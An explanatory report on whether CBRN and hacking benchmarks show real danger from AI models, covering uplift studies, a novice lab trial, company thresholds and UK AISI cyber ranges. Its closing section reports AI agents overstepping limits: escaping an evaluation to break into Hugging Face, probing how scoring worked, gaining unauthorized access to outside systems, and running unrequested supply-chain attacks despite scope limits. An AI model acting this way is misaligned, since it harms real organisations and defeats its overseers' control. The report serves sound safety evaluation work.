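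Information about the threats is also spread across agencies. *After Mythos*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, recommends that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence collect classified intelligence on AI risks and work with CAISSI, which is better placed to learn from companies and outside evaluations. Test designers would need both kinds of information to know which tasks matter. Classified testing may be the only way to cover nuclear weapons properly, but it prevents independent researchers from checking whether the questions are good.

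### Testing people in all four CBRN domains

In July 2026, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study that tested people across all four CBRN domains. They propose that researchers decide before they start who takes part, which parts of an attack the study covers, and how much improvement counts.

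They tested this with 527 participants who had little relevant training. Participants wrote plans for a fictional attacker. Some had only ordinary internet tools, and some had an unreleased AI model from the start. Others planned without the model on the first day and revised their plans with it on the second. This let the researchers measure how much the model helped people write a plan separately from how much it helped them improve one. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

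An improvement counted as "material uplift" only if it was statistically significant, equaled at least 10% of the scale, and appeared both in new plans and in revised ones. On a scale from 0% to 100%, a rise from 20% to 27% would not count, however many participants took part.

Only the radiological domain met this standard, and Gupta and colleagues describe it as only slightly above the threshold. The developers changed the model's training and its content filters, and in a repeat test it no longer exceeded the threshold. Amazon's automated suite for Nova 2.0 Lite tested biology and chemistry but not the radiological domain, where this uplift appeared. The study does not name its model, so this is not a direct comparison. Still, a regulator with only those benchmarks would have had no radiological score.

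Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better for 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, yet only the radiological plans showed material uplift. The quality of the instructions would not have predicted this difference either. One possible explanation is that participants could already find enough chemical information online.

The study also shows why the same number can mean different things in different domains. Gupta and colleagues used past plots to set thresholds for an attacker's chance of delivering a weapon. Attackers released an agent in about 55% of known chemical plots, 26% of biological ones and 7% of radiological ones. For the radiological plans, the lower of the two expert panels' average estimates was 23%, which exceeded the radiological threshold but would have fallen below the chemical and biological ones.

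These historical thresholds are not very reliable. The radiological one comes from three releases in 42 plots, and it is low partly because past attackers rarely succeeded. Material uplift is a more reliable measure because it compares participants who had the model with those who did not. But nobody carried out the plans, so all the scores are opinions about what would have happened. The nuclear exercise covered obtaining and moving material but not building a weapon, so much of the nuclear domain remains untested.

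### Each domain contains many tasks

Laurent and colleagues found that models' performance varied widely across biology skills. Models were good at reading a figure or table they were given, but much worse at finding the right entry in a specialized database. On DNA tasks, they did better at judging a whole sequence than at picking out a particular part of it. The researchers warn that an overall score can hide specific weaknesses, whereas regulators worry that it will hide one unusual strength.

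Gupta and colleagues found a similar split in chemistry. The model did not materially improve the scientific parts of participants' plans, but it helped them revise the operational parts, such as avoiding detection. In at least one domain, the model had opposite effects on new and revised plans. Any single chemistry or biology score has to combine such results, and the method used to combine them affects which models look dangerous.

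Cyber threats are just as varied. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint statement about AI and cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data secret. The agencies confirmed that US AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use, The Paypers reports, but did not say which systems were affected. They saw no immediate and widespread threat but called for faster upgrades. In a separate announcement, the NSA described the discoveries and possible advances in quantum computing as a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

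Two days earlier Anthropic had published a cryptographic result of its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) quotes the company as saying that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind two encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The method beats earlier ones only for keys much larger than anyone uses. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the method would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe.

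The agencies may have meant this result, others, or both. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure provider, said the company had been briefed on "something" but could not yet give all the details, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

A test of network attack probably would not have measured this ability directly. WMDP's cyber questions cover studying a target, preparing an attack, breaking in and keeping control, which are different tasks from inventing a mathematical method. A conventional benchmark also needs known answers, and nobody had made this discovery before. Expert cryptographers had to check the result, and even they may struggle. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that an engineer at the security firm Trail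 of Bits said such findings are hard to verify because the computers they target don't exist yet.

A model this good at mathematics might also do well on hacking tests, and a regulator could then classify it correctly for the wrong reason. The classified US benchmark may even include codebreaking, since the NSA specializes in it. Anthropic described its research as part of evaluating its models, so a capability evaluation did find this ability. But that evaluation was open-ended research by the developer, not a fixed set of tasks that a regulator can run on every model.

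The table shows which stages of work the public tests cover in each domain.

| Domain | Background knowledge | Planning and troubleshooting | Getting materials or access | Physical or live work | Use and avoiding detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | WMDP, Virology Capabilities Test | LAB-Bench, LABBench2, Virology Capabilities Test | Some WMDP questions | None | Some WMDP questions |
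| Chemical | WMDP, DualChem | DualChem | Some WMDP questions | None | Some WMDP questions |
| Radiological | Little or none | None | None | None | None |
| Nuclear | NuclearQAv2, on engineering | None | None | None | None |
| Cyber | WMDP | WMDP, capture-the-flag exercises | WMDP, capture-the-flag exercises | Capture-the-flag exercises | Some WMDP questions |

The study by Gupta and colleagues covers some of the empty cells, but only through people's written plans. None of the benchmarks covers physical work in any CBRN domain.

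### How an average hides a dangerous peak

Suppose a regulator averages a model's scores in the five domains and imposes extra duties if the average is above 55%, and that experts regard a score of 80% in any single domain as a sign of serious danger. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear | Cyber | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40% | 45% | 90% | 30% | 45% | 50% |
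| D | 58% | 60% | 57% | 55% | 60% | 58% |

The rule covers Model D, which is moderately good in every area but not dangerous in any of them. It misses Model C because four low scores offset the 90%. Model C could still help an attacker build a radiological weapon, even though it is bad at biology.

Averaging over questions instead of domains can make this worse. In a suite with 1,000 biology questions and 50 radiological ones, a model that went from getting every radiological question wrong to getting them all right would raise its overall score by less than five percentage points.

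Regulators could set a threshold for each domain and cover any model that exceeds one of them. This is better than averaging the scores, but it produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, then at least one of five tests will flag that model about 23% of the time, and at least one of 20 tests about 64% of the time. In practice the errors would overlap, so the increase would be smaller. Regulators can demand stronger evidence from each test, as Gupta and colleagues did with a statistical correction for multiple comparisons, but stricter tests are more likely to miss a real danger.

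### What it would take to widen the tests

People who favour benchmarks can reasonably reply that regulators should fill the gaps by adding tests. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could repeat the DualChem process in any domain the government cares about. A radiological benchmark is probably feasible because much of the science is unclassified, and a government could keep a nuclear benchmark secret. These additions would leave fewer empty cells in the table above, and a regulator using separate thresholds would be less likely to miss a model like C.

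Widening the suite takes time and scarce experts. Scale announced its partnership with the government centre in February 2025, about 20 months before DualChem came out. Biologists who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote most of LABBench2's literature questions and revised them over several rounds. Radiological and nuclear specialists are probably harder to find, and Gupta and colleagues drew their technical experts in those two domains largely from the same pool. Trials with people are even more demanding. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to find 527 participants, and used 67 experts to score the plans. Designers also have to keep replacing questions as models improve, as they did with LAB-Bench within two years.

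Some gaps would remain no matter how much money was spent on testing. A written test can't show whether someone could do the laboratory work, and no one can ethically test a complete weapon. A general exam may not work for specialized biological models. Designers also can't write tasks for abilities they haven't imagined. They can add more codebreaking to their cyber tests now, but they would be doing so after the companies' discoveries.

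## Does a high score in biology or chemistry mean that a model would help someone build a weapon?

A high score in biology or chemistry does not by itself mean that a model would help someone build a weapon. AI models outscore expert virologists on written tests of laboratory troubleshooting. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, beginners with such models were no more likely to complete the core steps of making a virus than beginners with only the internet. That trial used models from mid-2025, and very few people in either group succeeded, so it doesn't show that newer models are safe.

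The problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure. A written driving exam, for example, is a poor test of whether someone can park, even if it tests the rules of the road well. A biology benchmark may be an excellent test of what a model knows, but regulators want to use it to estimate how much the model would help a malicious person in practice. To build a weapon with the model's help, that person would also have to get the right answer out of the model, recognize the wrong ones, do the work by hand and succeed at everything else the project involves.

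### Models against experts

The Virology Capabilities Test drew attention to this problem in April 2025. According to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, virologists averaged 22.1% on the test's troubleshooting questions in their own areas of expertise, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Seth Donoughe, who helped write the test, said people who tried to make bioweapons in the past had often failed because they lacked the right expertise.

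Scores have risen since then. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, from May 2026, reports that the latest models score 55% to 61%, about the same as teams of top virologists. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test has similar questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists a score of 61% for its model on that test, compared with 31% for human experts.

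These comparisons probably exaggerate the models' lead over a working virologist. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts taking tests of this kind had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and their colleagues. A virologist whose experiment is failing can ask a colleague and return to the problem the next day. Each question also lists between four and ten statements, and test-takers get credit only if they identify all the correct ones, although finding three out of four might be enough to rescue the experiment. Models also lose some of their advantage on more realistic questions, as their lower scores on LABBench2 showed.

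### Giving the models to people

Zhang and colleagues tested how well people did biology tasks with and without AI models, which is a step closer to misuse than testing models alone. They used eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer coding tasks. People with models were 4.16 times as accurate as people without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

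However, the models often did better alone than with a person using them. Novices with AI help scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Hindustan Times. Two of the models they could use, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored 43.8% and 37.6% on their own. The size of this gap is uncertain because the group had only ten people. But the novices did not get the full benefit of the models' ability, even though the task was entirely on a screen.

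In their Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues also found that models often gave expert-level instructions without providing material uplift. They conclude that giving such instructions is now a baseline capability, so it no longer distinguishes one model from another.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how well people could do practical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour laboratory sessions between June and August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, so blocked requests can't be the reason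 for a weak result.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a virus and measure RNA. The virus was a common laboratory tool that doesn't appear to cause disease. Participants received no instructions and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

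The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether someone completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to show whether the models helped or hindered.

The models look somewhat more useful on individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and the people with models succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with models than without.

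Because so few people finished the core tasks, the researchers later pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62, which would mean that it helped substantially. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it makes better use of the data.

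### What the trial leaves open

The trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Hong and colleagues had assumed that about 19% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40% would with it. Far fewer than 19% completed them without AI, which left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A model could therefore have helped considerably without producing a statistically significant result.

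Participants also had an easier task than a real attacker in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and the researchers simplified some of the work, particularly the DNA assembly. It was harder in other ways, because they had only eight weeks and could use the models only during sessions.

This trial did not cover the purchase of materials, which matters when comparing it with companies' own tests. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards in 2025 partly because the company's trials found notable uplift for novices on acquiring bioweapons. Hong's participants had access to the same model and showed no clear benefit across the core laboratory tasks. Both results can be right because they concern different parts of an attack.

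The trial's biggest limitation now is the age of the models it tested. Participants began with systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and got access to GPT-5 partway through. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models, so regulators have to guess how much newer models with higher test scores would change the result.

That guess depends on why the older models helped so little. One explanation is that lab work relies on tacit knowledge, skills that people learn by watching and practising, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging by eye whether they are healthy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. A chatbot that knows more virology would not necessarily teach these skills better.

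But the models also gave a lot of bad advice. Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, told Hindustan Times that they often produced answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Hong and colleagues found that the models frequently generated incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. An analysis of participants' conversations by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the think tank RAND, summarized by Homeland Security News Wire, also found frequent errors and suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. Developers can fix wrong answers by building better models. If errors were much of what held participants back in 2025, models with higher scores could give more practical help.

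The models may also have helped less because of how people used them. Four in ten people with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. Still, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. A member of the trial team warns in a METR post (2026) that trials like this may underestimate a model's real-world effect, because people need time to learn how to use it and other companies may take months to build tools around it.

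### When every step has to work

Making a weapon takes many steps, and failure at any one of them can end the project. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, points out that if each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1%. Olvera argues that AI helps with planning and research, but that most of the remaining steps are physical and the overall odds stay very low.

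The table shows an example with five steps and invented numbers. The last column is the product of the other five, which assumes that each person gets one try at each step and that success at one step doesn't affect the next.

| Person and help | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner without a model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Beginner; model doubles the chance at step 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 2% | 0.2% |
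| Beginner; model multiplies every chance by 1.4 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 56% | 2.8% | 0.54% |
| Skilled person without a model | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 6.6% |
| Skilled person; model triples the chance at step 5 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 30% | 19.7% |

Doubling a beginner's chance at step 4 raises the overall chance of success by only a tenth of a percentage point, because 98% of attempts at step 5 still fail. A benchmark that tested the knowledge needed for step 4 might show a large improvement even though the beginner would still almost certainly fail.

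The overall chance has nevertheless doubled. This hardly matters if one person tries, but if a thousand people try, the expected number of successes rises from one to two. How much a small improvement matters therefore depends on how many people would attempt an attack, which no benchmark measures. That number is probably low. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim observes that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the article adds that those who do rarely have deep biological expertise.

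People who worry more about AI can reply that a model may help at several steps at once. In the third row, a 40% improvement at every step, close to the estimate from Hong and colleagues, makes overall success more than five times as likely. Their trial doesn't show gains multiplying like this. In the pooled analysis, the improvement in completing all three core tasks was 1.32 times, about the same as for a single task. But the interval ran from 0.69 to 2.35, so some compounding is possible.

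Forecasters also expect the risk of an outbreak to rise much less than performance in the laboratory. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, which would still be very serious.

Help for skilled people is a stronger reason for concern. In the last two rows of the table, a model that triples the chance of success at one weak step adds 13 percentage points to the overall chance, because the person can already do the rest. Skilled people can also ask precise questions and notice when an answer is wrong, and Hong's beginners struggled with both. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 improved the efficiency of a molecular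 cloning protocol 79-fold. This shows that a model can contribute more to laboratory work than the trial of beginners would suggest, although the research was legitimate and doesn't show that the model could help with a weapon.

There is little direct evidence about expert teams. METR says that studies of them would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define. Regulators currently have a laboratory trial of the people least likely to succeed, but no comparable trial of expert teams, which are the most likely to succeed.

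### Known weapons and new ones

Anthropic's safety policy treats help for beginners and help for capable teams as separate risks. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the policy, defines the first risk, CB-1, as giving people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, significant help in making and using known chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons.

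Anthropic reworded CB-2 in version 3.3 of the policy. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version described a model that could assist moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new version describes a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but it reads more like a higher bar, since a model can be very useful to a team of specialists without being able to replace them.

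Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the CB-1 threshold, partly because the model could give specific, practical information that could save even experts substantial time. This is evidence about how useful the model is to people, not just whether its answers are correct. The model also reached the top of many of the concrete tests (*Section 2*), so Anthropic had to rely partly on judgement when it concluded that the overall risk of catastrophe remained low.

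Later decisions about CB-1 have been partly precautionary. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, and its *Transparency Hub* says the same of Claude Sonnet 5.5, which has the same chemical and biological protections. Treating a model this way is a decision about safeguards, which the company can make without proving that a beginner could build a weapon. By contrast, Anthropic considered the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5 limited, though uncertain, for people who otherwise lack the ability to make such weapons.

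In Anthropic's view, none of these models crossed the CB-2 threshold, but some of the decisions were close. In June 2026, the company described its judgement about Claude Mythos 5 as much less clear than for earlier models. It believed that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic could still place the model below CB-2 because the reworded definition sets the threshold at replacing a leading specialist rather than at giving significant help.

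Human testing had the most influence on the CB-2 decision for the next version, Claude Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's independent review of the public evidence found that most of Anthropic's case rested on red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model. In these sessions, models fell short on strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and appropriately confident technical advice. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of was a sequence-design task that Anthropic introduced in May with Claude Opus 4.8.

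Anthropic had good reason to rely on human red-teamers. A test with known answers is a poor way to measure whether a model can invent something new, and a model can do well on technical questions while choosing a hopeless strategy. But red-teaming is harder for outsiders to repeat than a benchmark, so they mostly have to trust the company's account of how capable the testers were, how long they tried and how they judged the results.

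### How much should a score count?

A high score is a good reason to investigate a model further, but it is weak evidence that the model would help someone build a weapon. The evidence gets weaker as more models score high. Suppose a regulator is considering 20 models, two of which would give an attacker serious help. If four models beat experts on a written test, including both dangerous ones, half of the high scorers are dangerous. If 18 models beat the experts, again including both dangerous ones, only 11% of the high scorers are dangerous, hardly more than the 10% among all 20 models.

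METR similarly argues that benchmark scores could help rule out serious risk while models did worse than experts. Now that models beat experts on most of these biology tests, the scores can no longer do that, and they can't show how dangerous the models are. In July 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* had already called for detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment before anyone made stronger claims about biological and chemical risks.

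A regulator could reasonably respond to a high score by requiring expert testing, along with safeguards that it can relax if the results are reassuring. Some false alarms are acceptable when the possible harm is a pandemic. Banning a model or permanently restricting it should require evidence that the model helps people build weapons, such as a trial with a comparison group or consistent findings from independent experts.

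A low score should usually be treated as stronger evidence than a high one, provided the test is relevant and the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. A model that can't work out from a written description why an experiment failed is unlikely to be able to guide a beginner through a real one. But whether a score is low depends on how people do on the same test. A score of 25% on the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, is above the average for expert virologists.

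A low score in virology also does not show that a model is safe in chemistry, where regulators have less evidence of any kind. The laboratory trial covered only biology, and a chemistry exam would not measure the help with operational planning that Gupta and colleagues observed.

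## Do hacking benchmarks show what a model can do to real systems?

Hacking benchmarks are better evidence of what a model could do in a real attack than biology exams are of whether it could help make a real weapon, because the model does the hacking itself and testers can see whether it succeeded. But the easier tests no longer distinguish between the best models, and even the hardest simulations leave out the network's human defenders. Some of the clearest evidence that models can break into real systems comes from tests that went wrong.

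### From exam questions to real systems

The least realistic cyber tests are written questions, such as the cyber part of WMDP. They are cheap to run but measure only knowledge. The model doesn't have to use a tool, recover from a mistake or break into anything.

Capture-the-flag exercises require the model to break in, but the designers have usually planted the weakness, so there is always something to find. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, says in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that even expert-level exercises only test specific skills in isolation, whereas real attacks can involve dozens of steps across several machines.

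Other tests require the model to reproduce or exploit flaws that researchers have already found in real software. *FrontierCyber*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, points out that the causes and fixes of such flaws are often public, so a model may succeed partly by remembering them. These tests can't show whether the model would have found the flaw before anyone else did.

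A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines used to test whether a model can sustain a long operation. Most ranges lack the ordinary users and forgotten equipment found in real organizations, and have no staff who might notice the intrusion.

The most realistic tests use real systems with their defences in place. AISI let several models look for weaknesses in a copy of its research platform, with the same defences as the live version. Every model found something worth fixing, which helped AISI's engineers. But a test that every model passes can't help a regulator decide which models are dangerous.

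### Tests that no longer separate the best models

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Cyber benchmarks have saturated quickly. No model could complete AISI's expert-level exercises before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

By May 2026, AISI was also running out of long tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes six self-contained exercises that AISI estimates would each take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed a limit on how much text the model could process.

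AISI normally keeps that limit because models without it succeed so often that it can't calculate how long a task they can handle. It acknowledges that the results understate what the models can do. Keeping the limit is sensible for following a trend, but a regulator who used the same results to decide whether a model was dangerous would be relying on figures that are too low.

In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026), David Slater said his security company, Armadin, had concluded by late 2025 that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" and "useless". Its AI agents had surpassed all of them within four weeks. Armadin sells continuous security testing by AI, so it benefits when customers distrust the standard tests. Its agents also relied on additional training and human expertise, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary model would do, although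 a well-funded attacker could make the same effort.

Academics have similar complaints about older tests. In *CyberExplorer*, Rani, Shukla and colleagues (2026) object that existing evaluations set the goal in advance and count only success or failure, whereas real attackers explore without knowing what they will find. *PACEbench* adds cyber defences because earlier benchmarks often lack the complexity of real systems. These researchers had an incentive to criticize older tests because they were introducing their own, but AISI has no product to sell and its results support their criticisms.

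Saturation makes it harder to settle arguments about individual models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the abilities of Mythos Preview, partly because GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cyber benchmarks. The sceptics may be right, but when two models both score close to 100%, the benchmark is too easy to show whether one is much more capable than the other.

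### AISI's simulated networks

AISI built a range called "The Last Ones" to test longer attacks. It simulates a company network that takes 32 steps to take over, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

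In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to solve a second range, based on industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's true success rate. If it succeeds in 3 of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between 6 and 3 successes could be luck. An attacker may not care much about the exact rate, because even at 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is about 97%.

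That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. This is true on The Last Ones, which has no active defenders, lacks defensive tools that are common in real networks, and doesn't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. On a defended network, a clumsy first attempt might get the attacker locked out before the second. The range also gives the model access to the network at the start, which a real attacker would have to gain first. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

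AISI meant its next range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network has stronger security controls, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the designers did not deliberately add a way in.

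On 1 December AISI announced that two models had solved the simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists important limits to these results. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it, and one standard Windows defence was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks today. A setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without any login details.

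The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's design, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization or evade a capable security team. It also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The test was probably easier than attacking a large bank but harder than attacking many small businesses.

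### Scoring attacks on real systems

Irregular released FrontierCyber in June 2026 to test models on real products, including phones, databases and network equipment. Before each run, Irregular sets the system, the goal and the model's starting position. The goal might be to read a protected file, and a hidden piece of text proves that the model reached it. Irregular doesn't plant flaws or tell the model where to look, so it doesn't know in advance whether or how the model can succeed.

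This makes scoring difficult. Designers who plant a flaw know roughly how hard it is to find, but Irregular has to predict the difficulty from features such as how complex the system is, how closely experts have already examined it and how strong its defences are. It labels each challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite based on that prediction. After the run, automated checks and human experts examine what the model did, and Irregular compares the results with its predictions. It gives separate credit for partial progress, such as finding a real flaw but not reaching the goal.

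Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber and two other sets of tests. The table also includes AISI's result for the same two models on Zero Energy.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
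| CyScenarioBench: attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

The gap between the two models ranges from zero to 100 percentage points, depending on the test. They look almost equal on the short tasks on simulated networks because both score near the maximum, and completely different on Zero Energy because its difficulty happens to fall between their abilities. Both results are correct, but a regulator who saw only one could badly misjudge how much had changed.

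Evasion barely improved, and it would probably matter most against security teams, which AISI's ranges lack. Averaging the three kinds of short task would hide how little evasion improved, because the average would rise from 77% to 84%.

The FrontierCyber results also suggest that the difficulty labels are rough. If the labels were accurate, success should fall as difficulty rises, but Sol solved a slightly larger share of the Hard challenges than of the Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Chance could explain some of this. Irregular acknowledges that its predictions have error bars, which is why it judges a model on the whole suite. Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges and Astra solved 86, an increase that holds however the challenges are labeled. A law that covered any model able to solve a third of the Hard challenges would depend entirely on the labels.

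Astra also found several zero-days (flaws that a product's maker doesn't yet know about) in widely used software and on mobile devices. These findings are strong evidence that the model can do real damage, although one of the attacks worked only because Irregular had turned off a browser protection that ordinary users have. Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model did not succeed against "fully hardened targets".

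That conclusion seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. OpenAI placed Astra at this level after combining public and private benchmarks with experts' assessments. OpenAI may have been cautious, or the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". AISI uses the word for a network with no security team. A regulator would need to define the term before using it in a rule.

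### What a model does unasked

In all the tests above, someone told the model to attack. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). METR, which investigated, thought the agents acted mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

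The incident is better evidence of ability than most benchmark scores because the target was a real company. But nobody set it up as an experiment, so it is much worse evidence of how often such attacks would happen or which models are most likely to carry them out. It was also difficult to reconstruct. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside investigators had six days to go through more than 70,000 messages and files. They relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. They don't think that agent deceived them, but they can't confirm this.

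Other tests have gone wrong in similar ways. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during its cyber evaluations, after a configuration mistake left a test environment connected to the internet. AISI says that in an exercise involving seven models and 122 runs, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

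In an experiment published in September, AISI gave models a security test in a simulated environment and recorded whether they attacked targets outside the test's scope. GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Astra still did this occasionally when the instructions explicitly limited the test to certain local systems.

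These percentages don't predict how often Astra would attack real software. AISI had switched off the filters designed to block such activity, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Astra also often asked for permission, which a human supervisor would presumably have refused. Instead, it received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

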